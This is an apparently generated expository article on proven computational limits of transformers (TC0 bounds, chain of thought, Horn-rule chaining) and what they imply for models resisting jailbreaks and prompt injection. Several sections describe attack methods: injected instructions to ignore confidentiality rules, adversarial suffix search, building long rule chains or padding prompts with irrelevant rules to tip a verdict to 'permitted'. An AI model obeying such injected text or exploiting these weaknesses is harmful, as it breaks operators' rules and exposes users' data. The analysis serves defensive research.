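# What the Computational Limits of Transformers Imply for the Robustness of Rule-Following

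## Rules, transformers and the limits of fixed depth

The transformer is the neural network design behind almost every large language model in use. Theorists study it as a model of computation, as they do the Turing machine and the logic circuit, and have proved limits on what it can do. These limits concern expressivity, the set of functions that a network can compute with some setting of its weights, whether or not training finds that setting.

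Language models also work under rules. Developers train them to refuse certain requests, companies that build products on them add their own instructions, and some users write inputs meant to make them break both. The proven limits on what transformers can compute may explain some of the attacks that succeed. If applying a rule takes ten dependent steps and the network has room for eight, the model may well get some inputs wrong, and an attacker needs only one of them. But a model can also break a rule that takes hardly any computation, such as an order never to print a certain word, and a theorem about hard problems doesn't explain that failure. How far the limits predict successful attacks therefore depends on what the theorems cover and what an attack requires.

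### How a transformer computes

A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes the standard formal version. The input layer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, by adding a vector for the token's identity to a vector for its position. Each later layer takes in one vector per position and returns a new vector for each. After the last layer, the vector at the final position determines the next token. A single pass is one run through the layers, which produces one token.

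Information moves between positions only through attention, the first half of each layer. For every position the layer computes a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors. The score that position i gives to position j is the inner product of i's query and j's key, divided by a constant. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights:

weight of j = exp(score of j) / (sum of exp(score) over all positions)

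Position i receives the average of all the values under these weights. The weights are positive and sum to one, so a token can gain weight only if others lose it. Suppose the last position gives three earlier tokens scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If someone inserts a fourth token that scores 3, the new token gets a weight of 0.64 and the first token's weight falls from 0.67 to 0.24, even though its score is still 2.

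The second half of the layer is a small feedforward network that processes each position separately. In models that generate text, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions.

A network's depth is its number of layers, which the designers fix when they build the model. Within a layer, all positions compute at once, each from the output of the layer below, so a result computed at one position in layer 5 cannot affect another position before layer 6. A network of 40 layers has 40 sequential stages whether the prompt is ten words long or a hundred thousand, because a longer prompt only adds parallel work within each stage. Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers*, note that recent efficiency improvements, such as faster attention and networks that activate only some of their weights, do not change this sequential depth.

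### Circuits as a measure

Complexity theory already had a tool for studying computation in a fixed number of parallel stages, the Boolean circuit. This is a loop-free network of logic gates that takes n bits and returns an answer. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Depth corresponds to the time the circuit needs if every gate works as soon as its inputs arrive. Each circuit handles only one input length, so theorists study how size and depth grow across a family of circuits, one for each n. They usually require the family to be uniform, meaning that one simple procedure generates all its circuits.

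AC0 is the class of problems that such families can solve with constant depth and polynomial size (n² or n⁵ gates, say, but not 2ⁿ). The gates are AND, OR and NOT, and an AND or OR gate may take any number of inputs. These circuits cannot count, and the standard example is parity, which asks whether the number of 1s in the input is odd. Johan Håstad proved in 1986 that an AND/OR/NOT circuit of depth d needs exp(n^(1/(d−1))) gates to compute parity, up to a constant factor in the exponent, and *Formalizing PARITY Circuit Lower Bounds in Lean* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof.

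TC0 is the same class with one more kind of gate, majority, which outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. With majority gates, a circuit can test whether at least k inputs are 1, which makes parity easy to compute. For every odd k, the circuit tests whether the count is at least k and also at most k, and a final OR gate combines the results. Five input bits need the tests for 1, 3 and 5. Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0*, lists addition, multiplication and division of very long integers among the operations inside TC0. The TC0 bound therefore does not rule out multi-digit addition, which Yuan and colleagues give as an example of something a constant-depth transformer cannot compute. These circuits do lack room for a chain of dependent steps that lengthens with the input.

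P is the class of problems solvable in polynomial time by an ordinary sequential computer, where each step can depend on the one before. Every problem in uniform TC0 is also in P. Most theorists believe that P is larger, but there is no known proof.

### Why a single pass stays inside TC0

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves the main limit on transformers. If a transformer has a fixed number d of layers and its internal numbers have at most c·log n bits on inputs of n tokens, then a uniform family of threshold circuits of constant depth and polynomial size computes the same function. Any problem that such a transformer decides in a single pass is therefore in TC0.

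The proof replaces each part of the network with a small circuit. It starts with functions of very few bits, which can be written as lookup tables because an input of c·log n bits has only n^c possible values. One AND gate recognises each possible value, and for each output bit an OR gate collects the values for which that bit should be 1. For 1,024 tokens and c = 2, the input has 20 bits, so the table needs about a million AND gates, which is still only n². Counting the negations, the table has depth 3, however complicated the function.

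Nearly everything in a transformer layer has this form. The score for a pair of positions depends on two short vectors, and the feedforward network works on one position at a time. The exception is the sum in the attention average, which draws on all n positions and is far too large for a table. Here the majority gates do their work, because a threshold circuit of constant depth can add n short numbers. Write a for the depth of that adding circuit. A layer then costs 3 levels for the scores, a for their total, 3 for the weighted values, a for the sum of those values and 3 for the feedforward part. The embedding of the tokens adds 3 more at the start, so the whole circuit has depth

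3 + (9 + 2a)d

For a network of 32 layers this is 291 + 64a. A longer prompt makes the tables bigger but does not change the depth. Merrill and Sabharwal attribute the limit to parallelism, the property that makes transformers practical to train at enormous scale. They speculate that any equally parallel design would have a similar limit.

The result depends on assumptions about attention and precision, and theorists have varied both. Proofs often replace softmax with a simpler rule. "Unique hard" attention puts all the weight on a single top-scoring position, and transformers that use it recognise only languages in AC0. "Average hard" attention divides the weight equally among the positions that tie for the top score. With logarithmic precision, transformers that use either average hard attention or the softmax of real models stay within TC0.

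Precision affects the bound more than attention does. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved that a transformer with a constant number of bits per number is limited to AC0, so it cannot compute parity on long enough inputs. Real models do use a fixed 16 or 32 bits, whatever the prompt. Logarithmic precision is an idealisation in which each number has just enough bits to index every position, so 11 bits cover 2,048 positions and 20 bits cover about a million. Chiang showed that a softmax transformer stays within TC0 even with polynomially many bits. Rounding also matters. Chiang's proof for softmax computes the exact sum and rounds once at the end, whereas hardware rounds after every addition. Li and colleagues proved that the TC0 bound still holds with rounding at every step for fixed-point numbers of logarithmic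 length, but in 2024 they left the floating-point case open.

More recent results depend less on the details of the model. In *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) studied transformers that receive filler tokens after the input, which allow more parallel computation. If each position has enough bits to encode its place in the sequence, these transformers match AC0 exactly under constant precision and TC0 exactly under growing precision, whether they use softmax or average hard attention. Neither greater width nor precision beyond logarithmic makes them more expressive. Extra depth does, because a transformer that repeats a block of its layers more times as the input grows matches circuit classes whose depth also grows.

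### What written steps add

A model can also lengthen its computation by writing a chain of thought, which is intermediate text that it produces and then reads back before it answers. Each token from the last layer becomes input to the first layer, so the next pass can build on it using every layer. Li and colleagues describe this as resetting the depth of the intermediate result to zero. With T written tokens, the longest possible chain of dependent stages grows from the number of layers to roughly T times that number.

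The gain depends on how fast T grows relative to the input length n. If T grows only as log n, the transformer stays inside TC0 under the fixed-point assumptions above. There are only polynomially many sequences of log n tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so a circuit can check in parallel whether the transformer would generate each one, and output the answer from the one that passes. Checking them in parallel makes the circuit larger but adds only constant depth.

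Transformers with longer chains can exceed the bound if the usual conjectures hold. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved that a number of steps proportional to n is enough to simulate any finite automaton, a machine that reads one symbol at a time and remembers one of finitely many states. The transformer writes down the state after each symbol. With polynomially many steps, transformers solve exactly the problems in P. To show that they can solve every problem in P, the proof has each token record one step of a Turing machine: the new state, the symbol written and the head's direction. Attention finds the symbol now under the head by retrieving the most recent step at which the head was in the same position. The converse, that they solve only problems in P, is easier to prove because an ordinary computer can run the transformer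 in time roughly quadratic in the total number of tokens.

The construction assumes logarithmic precision, average hard attention, a mask that hides each token from itself, and a slightly generalised form of the normalisation step that real transformers use. Merrill and Sabharwal add that a polynomial number of passes through a large model would probably require too much computation in practice. Li and colleagues reach a similar conclusion using a construction that writes one token for each gate of a circuit, but they allow different weights for every input length.

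Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on problems that are serial according to theory. In one, the network receives a list of permutations of five objects and has to report the final arrangement. Networks trained without written steps mostly scored about 20 per cent, the rate expected from guessing among five options. Networks trained to write out the partial results solved the task even when they were shallow. To test whether the extra information in the training data explained the difference, the experimenters added a control network that received the same partial results as training targets but did not write them down before answering. At low depths, the control still did far worse. The scoring was slightly strict on the networks that wrote steps, because they got credit only if every token of the chain was correct, and a flawed chain can occasionally end in the right answer.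 But the experimenters designed the steps by hand, and a model that has to find useful steps for itself faces a harder task.

### What the theorems quantify over

A statement such as "transformers cannot solve this problem in a single pass" compresses several qualifications, and each of them matters for rules.

An upper bound such as TC0 holds for every possible setting of a transformer's weights, so it also applies to trained models. A positive result shows only that some suitable setting exists. Merrill and Sabharwal warn about their own constructions that even if a transformer could use intermediate steps well, it may never learn to.

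These limits also concern inputs of growing length. Every fixed transformer eventually fails on a problem outside TC0 as inputs get longer, but the theorem doesn't specify the length at which this happens, and a large network may handle every prompt that anyone sends. The parity result shows how wide the gap between theory and practice can be. In theory, constant precision rules parity out for long inputs, but in experiments by Li and colleagues, a single layer was enough to learn it at the lengths they tried.

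In this theory, a transformer solves a problem only if it answers correctly on every input, so one wrong answer at a given length counts as failure. Yuan and colleagues draw a related distinction between average error, which training reduces, and worst-case error, which may stay large. Attackers also care about the worst case, which is the best reason to expect complexity theory to have some bearing on attacks. But an attacker needs to cause a particular kind of violation using text they control. The theorem guarantees only that some input gets a wrong answer. It does not identify that input or show that it is easy to find, and the error may be useless to an attacker, such as refusing a harmless request.

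Finally, most of the impossibility results assume that TC0 differs from P or from some class in between. Kolaitis and Sengupta listed whether TC0 equals P as an open question in August 2026. The date matters because AI systems have begun to settle old problems in this field. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, a blog post of 25 November, described new proofs that VP differs from VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP question, and that matrix multiplication has exponent exactly 9/4. Neither result decides whether TC0 equals P. Aaronson now expects a proof of P ≠ NP before long, but a week later another blog post, Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), advised readers not to expect one soon. A proof that TC0 and P differ would remove the condition from the theorems about transformers but leave their other qualifications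 in place.

### Horn rules and forward chaining

Connecting these results with rule-following requires rules simple enough to analyze mathematically. The usual choice is the Horn rule, which has the form "if P and Q, then R". It can have any number of conditions, joined by "and", but only one conclusion.

Imagine an office assistant that handles confidential files and works under four such rules:

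- A → B: if a file comes from the legal department, it is privileged.
- B → C: if a file is privileged, it may not leave the firm.
- D → E: if the recipient has an outside address, sending the file takes it out of the firm.
- C and E → F: if the file may not leave the firm and sending would take it out, refuse.

A user asks the assistant to send a legal department file to an outside address. The facts are A and D. Forward chaining applies every applicable rule to the known facts, adds the conclusions to them, and repeats until nothing new follows.

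| Round | New conclusions | Known facts afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | none | A, D |
| 1 | B, E | A, B, D, E |
| 2 | C | A, B, C, D, E |
| 3 | F | A, B, C, D, E, F |

Three rounds produce the refusal, and a fourth would add nothing. B and E can appear in the same round because the order of rules within a round does not matter, but C depends on B and F depends on C, so those need separate rounds. The number of rounds therefore measures the serial part of the work, which requires depth. A network that performs one round per layer needs three layers here, while a chain of a thousand rules, each feeding the next, would take a thousand. Cleverer methods might handle the chain in fewer steps, but Merrill and Sabharwal's 2022 paper lists the satisfiability of Horn rules among the problems that no single pass can solve in general if TC0 differs from P. With chain of thought, the assistant can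 write down B and E, then C, then F, so that each pass has only a short step to take.

The assistant might get its rules in two ways. A prompt-specified rule is written in the model's input, usually in instructions that the operator of a service places before the user's message. A trained rule is learned by adjusting the model's weights until it refuses certain requests without a reminder. The two kinds of rule require different computations. The weights can specialise in one trained rule, but they must be able to carry out any rule the prompt contains, because a prompt-specified rule is part of the input.

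Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved an encouraging result about rules specified in the prompt. For any chosen depth, they constructed a transformer that evaluates every threshold circuit of that depth when the prompt contains the circuit and its input. Some setting of the weights can therefore follow written instructions perfectly, as long as the instructions describe a shallow computation in the right format. The result does not cover rules written in ordinary English alongside text added by an adversary.

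### How attackers break rules

A jailbreak is an input written to make a model break a rule it was trained or told to follow. The writer is normally the user, who may put a forbidden request inside a story, claim special authority or spread the request over several messages. In a prompt injection, someone puts hostile text in material the model reads while working, such as a web page or an email, to replace the real instructions. The user may be innocent. If the legal department's file contained an instruction for the assistant to ignore its confidentiality rules, that would be a prompt injection.

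Attackers can write such text by hand or have a program search for it. The program often searches for an adversarial suffix, a string that changes the model's behaviour when added to the end of a prompt. It starts with arbitrary tokens and measures how likely the model is to begin the forbidden answer. It then tries many small substitutions, keeps those that raise the likelihood, and repeats. If the program has access to the model's weights, it can calculate which substitutions look promising. Otherwise, it has to rely on the model's replies. The resulting suffix often reads as gibberish. This kind of search targets the model's worst-case behaviour rather than its behaviour on typical text.

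Researchers usually report the outcome as an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker causes the intended violation. This rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts the attacker can make. If every attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker with 100 attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Some experiments count single attempts and others count a request as a successful attack if any of many attempts works, so two published rates may not measure the same thing. The rate also depends on the judge, since a lenient one will count a vague or useless answer as a violation.

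### Computable, learned, robust, checkable

Statements that a model "can follow" a rule run together several properties that need separate evidence.

A rule is computable for a given kind of network if some setting of the weights makes the network apply the rule correctly to every input in question. Expressivity theory studies this property, which may depend on the network's depth or the amount of chain of thought. A small network can compute the office assistant's four rules, because the facts A to F allow only 64 combinations and a table could hold the answers.

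A rule is learned if training produces weights that apply it on ordinary inputs. The evidence is accuracy on test examples, ideally ones that differ from the training data in length and wording. But high accuracy does not show how the network gets its answers. In the example above, an assistant might refuse because it chains through B, C, E and F, or because refusals in its training data tended to mention the legal department. A test made up of typical requests may never distinguish these two explanations.

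A rule is robust if it holds on every input an attacker can supply, so robustness depends on which inputs those are. A rule may survive any rewording of the request and still fail when the attacker can append arbitrary tokens. If a rule is not computable, it cannot be robust over all inputs, because the model must get some of them wrong. But a computable rule is not necessarily robust. A ban on a single word, for example, takes very little depth to compute, but whether a trained model follows it under attack has to be tested experimentally.

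A rule is checkable if someone can establish, with a practical amount of effort, that a particular network never breaks it on the inputs that matter. Failed attacks do not establish this, since a later one may succeed. A program can try each of the 64 combinations of facts, but trying every input is impractical for free text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token suffixes. Someone would have to prove from the weights that the network follows the rule on all of them. The chain of thought that lets a model apply harder rules also makes such a proof harder, since, as Kolaitis and Sengupta note, a transformer with unlimited written steps can simulate any Turing machine.

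## Long chains of rules in a single pass

The office assistant's four rules take three rounds of forward chaining, and any modern network has more than enough layers for that. Long chains of rules cause trouble for a network that must answer at once, because its number of layers is fixed while the number of rounds needed depends on the prompt. No other kind of rule-breaking is more directly connected to the depth limit.

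### Why Horn rules are as hard as anything in P

The task is to decide whether a conclusion such as "refuse" follows from a list of facts and Horn rules. An ordinary computer can do this efficiently by forward chaining. Each round scans the rules once and either adds a conclusion or ends the process, so n statements require at most n rounds. The problem is therefore in P.

It is also P-complete, which means that a very simple procedure can translate every other problem in P into it. This is possible because Horn rules can describe a running computer. For a Turing machine that runs for T steps, we introduce a statement for every combination of time, cell and symbol, such as "at time 5, cell 3 holds a 0". If the machine's head is on the cell, the statement also includes the machine's state. The content of a cell at the next moment depends only on that cell and its two neighbours, so we can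 write the machine's program as a set of Horn rules. For example, if at time 5 cell 3 holds a 0 with the head on it in state q, and cells 2 and 4 hold 1s, then at time 6 cell 3 holds a 1.

The machine's input supplies the facts about time 0, and the query is whether the machine has accepted by time T. Forward chaining then simulates one step of the machine per round. The head can reach only about T cells in T steps, so the number of rules grows as T², which is polynomial. Two premises per rule are enough, since an intermediate statement can split a longer rule in two.

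If some fixed-depth transformer answered every such query correctly in a single pass, then by the TC0 bound, constant-depth circuits could do the same. For a given machine and input length, only the starting facts depend on the input, so the rules could be built into the circuits. The result would be constant-depth circuits for whatever problem the machine solves. Since this would hold for every polynomial-time machine, TC0 would equal P. If the two classes differ, every fixed-depth transformer that answers in a single pass gets some rule sets wrong. It must also make errors at arbitrarily large sizes, because a lookup table could correct any finite number of them. Merrill and Sabharwal based their 2022 result about Horn rules on this P-completeness.

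### Composing rules in pairs

The number of layers a chain needs depends on the kind of rule in it. Consider eight rules with one premise each, P0 → P1, P1 → P2 and so on up to P7 → P8, where P0 is a known fact and P8 means "refuse". A network that applies the rules once per layer derives P1 in the first layer and P8 in the eighth. With only six layers, it stops at P6 and does not derive "refuse".

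A faster method combines the rules before applying them to the facts. The first layer joins neighbouring rules into rules that span two links, such as P0 → P2 and P2 → P4. The second layer joins those into P0 → P4 and P4 → P8, and the third produces P0 → P8. Each layer doubles the number of links a rule can span, so a chain of 1,000 links takes ten layers of joining instead of 1,000.

When each rule has one premise, deciding whether one statement follows from another is the same as deciding whether a directed graph contains a path from one point to another, with statements as points and rules as arrows. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) explains this correspondence, which allows results about graphs to carry over to rules.

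The shortcut is harder to apply to rules with two premises, because joining them can produce rules with more premises. Joining "if A and B, then C" to "if C and D, then E" gives "if A, B and D, then E", which has three premises, and further joining can add more. With 30 statements, there are only 900 possible one-premise rules to track, but more than a billion possible sets of premises. If one of a rule's two premises is already a known fact, the network can drop it and treat the rule as having one premise. The hard cases are rules whose premises both need long derivations.

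This explains why one shortcut fails. Complexity theory makes it unlikely that another exists, as Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) point out in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*. NC is the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve with a depth of some fixed power of log n. Unless NC equals P, even transformers whose depth grows at that rate cannot decide whether a set of Horn rules is satisfiable. Most theorists believe that NC and P differ, though this too is unproven.

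### What logarithmic depth can do

The main results of the 2025 paper concern problems for which doubling works. Merrill and Sabharwal studied transformers that repeat a block of layers more times as the input grows, and proved that about log n repetitions are enough to decide whether a graph with n points has a path from one given point to another. Their network keeps a table with an entry for each pair of points. After ℓ repetitions, the entry for i and j records whether a path of at most 2^ℓ arrows leads from i to j. To update that entry, the network checks every possible midpoint k to see whether the table already records a path from i to k and another from k to j.

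The construction needs 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers for a graph of n points, so 32 layers are enough for up to 128 points and 80 layers for about 2.1 billion. Merrill and Sabharwal call the second limit practically unbounded, but the construction also requires n³ blank padding tokens to hold the midpoint checks. That is about two million tokens for 128 points and an unattainable number for billions. The construction also uses some attention heads that read the whole input in both directions, which models that generate text lack. The layer counts therefore show what depth permits with enough padding, and a real 32-layer model may handle only much smaller graphs.

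A small increase in depth therefore probably expands what a transformer can compute. A number of layers proportional to log n is enough to decide whether a path connects two nodes in a graph, a problem that is probably outside TC0. A network of fixed depth stays within TC0 with either polynomially greater width or about log n written steps.

Merrill and Sabharwal also tested whether training finds such solutions. They used a related problem in which the network reads a sequence of permutations of five objects and reports the running product after each one. Each network trained on 100 million sequences, and the experimenters recorded the last position at which it was still at least 95 per cent accurate. Among networks of 6 to 24 layers, the best runs fitted the line

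depth = 4.8 log₂(length) − 15.8

On this fit, a network needs about five more layers to double the length it can handle, so 6 layers reach about 23 permutations and 24 layers about 313. This is close to the four layers per doubling that the theoretical construction needs. Width helped far less, since doubling it in six-layer networks added only about seven permutations. For this problem, the limit on what a network can represent predicted quite well what training achieved.

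### Writing down each round

A chain of thought removes the limit for all Horn rules, because each pass then only has to find a rule whose premises are all in the text so far. The model never needs to write more conclusions than there are statements in the problem, and it only needs to be deep enough for one step.

But every step has to be right. If each step independently had a 99 per cent chance of being correct, a chain of 100 steps would be fully correct about 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent per step, this would rise to about 90 per cent. Real errors are not independent, and an attacker will choose problems on which they are common. Horn rules also cannot withdraw a conclusion, so a false statement, once written, stays among the facts and can trigger further rules. Omitting a true statement can prevent a refusal that depended on it.

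Taking a vote over many short chains does not replace one long chain. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) studies the problem of deciding which one of two targets a starting point connects to. It proves that a majority vote over polynomially many chains of constant length does barely better than guessing, unless TC0 contains every problem solvable with logarithmic memory. This is because counting the votes adds only constant depth.

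A second result is exact but assumes, for simplicity, that each written step reveals the neighbours of one point. If the graph consists of two separate paths of 100 links each, 99 steps are always enough to find the answer, while any method that takes 49 steps or fewer is right exactly half the time. In experiments with a small trained transformer and with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open reasoning model, Mirtaheri and colleagues found a range in which shortening the chain slightly required many extra attempts to compensate. An operator who checks a request against long rules by sampling many quick verdicts would face the same problem.

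### What an attacker gains

The theorem guarantees that failing rule sets exist, but not that they fit into a prompt or are easy to find. Longer chains are an obvious place for an attacker to look, because ordinary tests will seldom include them. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov et al., 2024) found that randomly generated graphs almost always need only one or two steps of lookahead, and that graphs become exponentially rarer as the number of steps they need grows. A model can therefore score well on random tests and still fail on a chain that someone builds on purpose.

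The attacker also needs to be able to add rules to the prompt. In the office example, the operator writes the rules and the user supplies only facts, such as where a file came from. Facts alone cannot make a derivation longer than the operator's rules allow, so a short rule set never requires many rounds. But if the assistant accepts new rules from the user or from a document, such as a statement that files with one label count as files with another, the attacker can make the chain as long as the prompt allows.

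Finally, the error has to help the attacker. A network that runs out of layers typically misses conclusions at the end of a chain. If the assistant complies by default and the rules derive "refuse", missing that conclusion lets the request through. If the assistant refuses by default and the rules derive "permitted", the same failure blocks a legitimate request, which is inconvenient but not a security breach. The operator can therefore choose the direction of such errors when writing the rules, although the theorem does not rule out a network that errs in the other direction.

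### Representable but not learned

A network deep enough to chain rules may still not have learned to do so. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) gave an early and unusually clear demonstration of this. It tested BERT, an early transformer that reads a text and classifies it without writing any steps, on small logic problems called SimpleLogic. Each problem has 5 to 30 statements of the form "Alice is happy", some given as facts, and up to four times as many rules, each with one to three premises. The network has to decide whether one further statement follows, which takes 0 to 6 steps of reasoning.

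Zhang and colleagues first proved that BERT can represent a perfect solution. They chose the weights by hand so that the first layer parses the text and each later layer performs one round of forward chaining. With n layers, this network solves every problem that needs up to n − 2 steps. When they ran it at BERT's standard size, it answered every problem of up to ten steps correctly and used only a small part of the available weights.

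They then trained the same architecture on examples. They sampled problems in two ways, because more than 99.99 per cent of problems drawn uniformly would have had the maximum of 30 statements and 120 rules. In "rules first", they drew the facts and rules at random and worked out the answer by forward chaining. In "labels first", they assigned true or false to every statement and then drew facts and rules consistent with those labels. Either method can produce every problem in the set. For each method they drew 80,000 examples at every reasoning depth, 560,000 in all, and set some aside for testing. They also trained a network on both kinds of data and tested it on a slightly altered version of "labels first" that offered more alternative proofs. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at each depth.

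| Trained on | Tested on | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
| Rules first | Labels first | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| Labels first | Labels first | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Labels first | Rules first | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |
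| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 98.8 | 98.1 | 95.6 |
| Both | Labels first, altered | 98.1 | 97.2 | 92.5 | 80.3 | 65.8 | 55.6 | 55.2 |

The networks did very well on problems from the source they were trained on but often little better than chance on the others, although the same method solves them all. A shortage of layers cannot explain this. The network trained on "labels first" did worst on two-step problems, and its accuracy then rose as the problems required more steps, whereas a shortage of layers would have made its accuracy fall.

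Zhang and colleagues concluded that the networks had learned statistical cues. One such cue is the number of rules. Adding a rule can never make a provable statement unprovable, so statements in problems with many rules are more likely to be true. In the "rules first" data, most problems with more than 40 rules had the answer "true". The researchers could balance the data to remove this cue for problems of up to 80 rules, but many other cues remained, and removing them all at once was infeasible.

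Cues of this kind give an attacker an easy way to push the answer in a known direction, which the complexity theorem does not. Padding a prompt with irrelevant rules leaves the correct answer unchanged, but a network that relies on the number of rules would become more likely to judge a statement proved, which benefits the attacker if that statement is "permitted".

### When training does find the procedure

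Later experiments showed that transformers can learn real chaining if the training data make the cues useless. Saparov and colleagues trained small networks to find the next step on a path through a graph. A six-layer network trained on ordinary random graphs did badly when it had to look several steps ahead. The same kind of network did almost perfectly on every test when its training graphs were spread evenly across levels of difficulty and contained no shortcuts. Its internal computations suggested the doubling method, because each layer merged sets of reachable points that the previous layer had computed. The pattern of learning was similar when the experimenters replaced the graphs with sentences such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus".

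However, a network trained on problems with up to 12 steps of look-ahead could also solve those with 13 and 14, but nothing longer. As the graphs grew, training failed more often, and adding parameters did not help. Letting the networks write intermediate steps made the task easier to learn, but they still had difficulty with large graphs, partly because a search towards a goal can take a wrong turn and then has to backtrack. Forward chaining avoids backtracking because even an unnecessary conclusion is true, but this method may require many more written steps.

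Theorists have since proved that, in simplified settings, training can find step-by-step methods. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) analyses a one-layer transformer on chains of assignments such as "b = −a, c = −b", where each value depends on the one before. It proves that gradient descent teaches the network to work through the chain in writing, including for chains of permutations that, if the usual conjectures hold, no single pass can handle in general.

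How far the skill extends beyond the training length depends on the operations in the chain. If exactly one operation leads from any given value to any other, as with turning a dial, the network can handle much longer chains than it trained on. With permutations, many operations move an object from one place to another. These draw attention away from the relevant assignment, so the network can handle only a constant multiple of its training length. Each further round of training on its own written solutions can then double that length.

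Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, obtained a similar result for searches with dead ends and backtracking. Two layers are enough to carry out such a search in writing, and training on suitably chosen examples provably produces a network that also works on new graphs. A single layer can do it only if its size grows with the square of the number of points. With k layers, for k of at least 3, the network can look 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead before it writes each step, which is 5 steps for five layers and 129 for ten.

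These proofs only partly answer the pessimism of 2022. They show that training can produce the right procedure under conditions the theorists chose and on data that contained the right steps. None of them covers problems that an adversary writes to cause an error.

### Frontier models without written steps

Small networks are a poor guide to how many links large commercial models can chain in a single pass, because the large models have learned from far more varied data. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, measured this with questions that the large models had to answer immediately, without writing out their reasoning. A two-hop question might ask which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died, so the model has to recall his age and use it to look up the element.

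Gemini 3 Pro answered 60 per cent of the two-hop questions and 34 per cent of the three-hop questions correctly. Claude Opus 4 scored 31 and 7 per cent respectively, and the much older GPT-4 scored 9.7 and 3.9 per cent. On four hops, every model was at or near chance. The Gemini figures are somewhat uncertain because users cannot switch off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt wrote the start of the model's answer and counted any response that came back with reasoning as wrong, but he may have missed a little hidden reasoning.

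The best scores depended on filler. When Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question, Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 46 to 60 per cent on two-hop questions and from 18 to 34 per cent on three-hop questions. Filler adds room for parallel work but no layers, so the models had not been fully using their depth without it.

Recalled facts also differ from rules in a prompt because the model has to find each one in its weights. Whether it can combine them depends partly on how it learned them. According to *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o failed to combine two invented facts learned through additional training, but could do so when one was an ordinary fact. Two rules that a developer adds through additional training may therefore fail to work together in an immediate answer, even if the model applies each one correctly.

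In the test closest to prompt-specified rules, Greenblatt put a lookup table for every hop into the prompt, so the model needed no knowledge of its own. When the prompt repeated the problem and the tables, Claude Opus 4.5 answered every two-hop and three-hop problem correctly, and more than 75 per cent of the four-hop problems. Each hop is a rule with one premise, and errors appeared at four hops, although the theoretical constructions handle chains of more than a hundred with 32 layers. An operator who needs an immediate verdict can avoid most of the risk by combining the chained rules in advance. For example, the office assistant's four rules can be reduced to one rule that says to refuse when a legal department file is going to an outside address, and applying it takes one round.

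## Rules that turn on a single word

Suppose the office assistant works under the rule "never send a client's file outside the firm unless the client has consented in writing". The assistant may send the file if an email on record states that the client has consented, and must refuse if the email states that the client has not consented. Applying this rule takes very few steps, so the limit on long chains does not matter. But transformers also have trouble with some functions whose value changes when a single symbol changes. This might make a rule more robust, because an attacker's small edits would have little effect on the verdict, or weaker, because the model could overlook the "not".

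### Measuring sensitivity

Complexity theorists usually study this question with strings of n bits, where each bit might record whether a certain word or condition is present. The sensitivity of a function at an input is the number of bits that would each change the function's value if flipped alone. The average sensitivity is the mean of this number over all 2ⁿ inputs, and the maximum sensitivity is its largest value at any input.

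Take the majority function on five bits. At 11100 the majority is 1, and flipping any of the three 1s changes it while flipping a 0 does not, so the sensitivity is 3. At 11111 no single flip matters and the sensitivity is 0. Parity has sensitivity 5 at both inputs, because every flip turns an odd count into an even one or the reverse. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, compare these functions with one that simply returns the first bit. For 101 bits the values are:

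| Function | Average | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 101 | 101 | 101 |
| Majority | about 8 | 0 | 51 |
| First bit | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Hahn (2019) points out in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* that interpreting nested negations amounts to computing parity. In "it is not true that the client did not consent", each "not" reverses the meaning, so the reader has to know whether the number of negations is odd or even. Most written rules are far less sensitive than parity. A rule that depends on k conditions has an average sensitivity of at most k, however long the surrounding text is.

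### How far one token can move the output

Hahn proved that under certain assumptions, changing one token of a long input barely changes a transformer's output. The argument starts from the attention weights, which must sum to one. If the network's weights are bounded, every attention score lies between some −A and A. The largest weight that one of n tokens can receive is then at most

exp(2A) / (n − 1)

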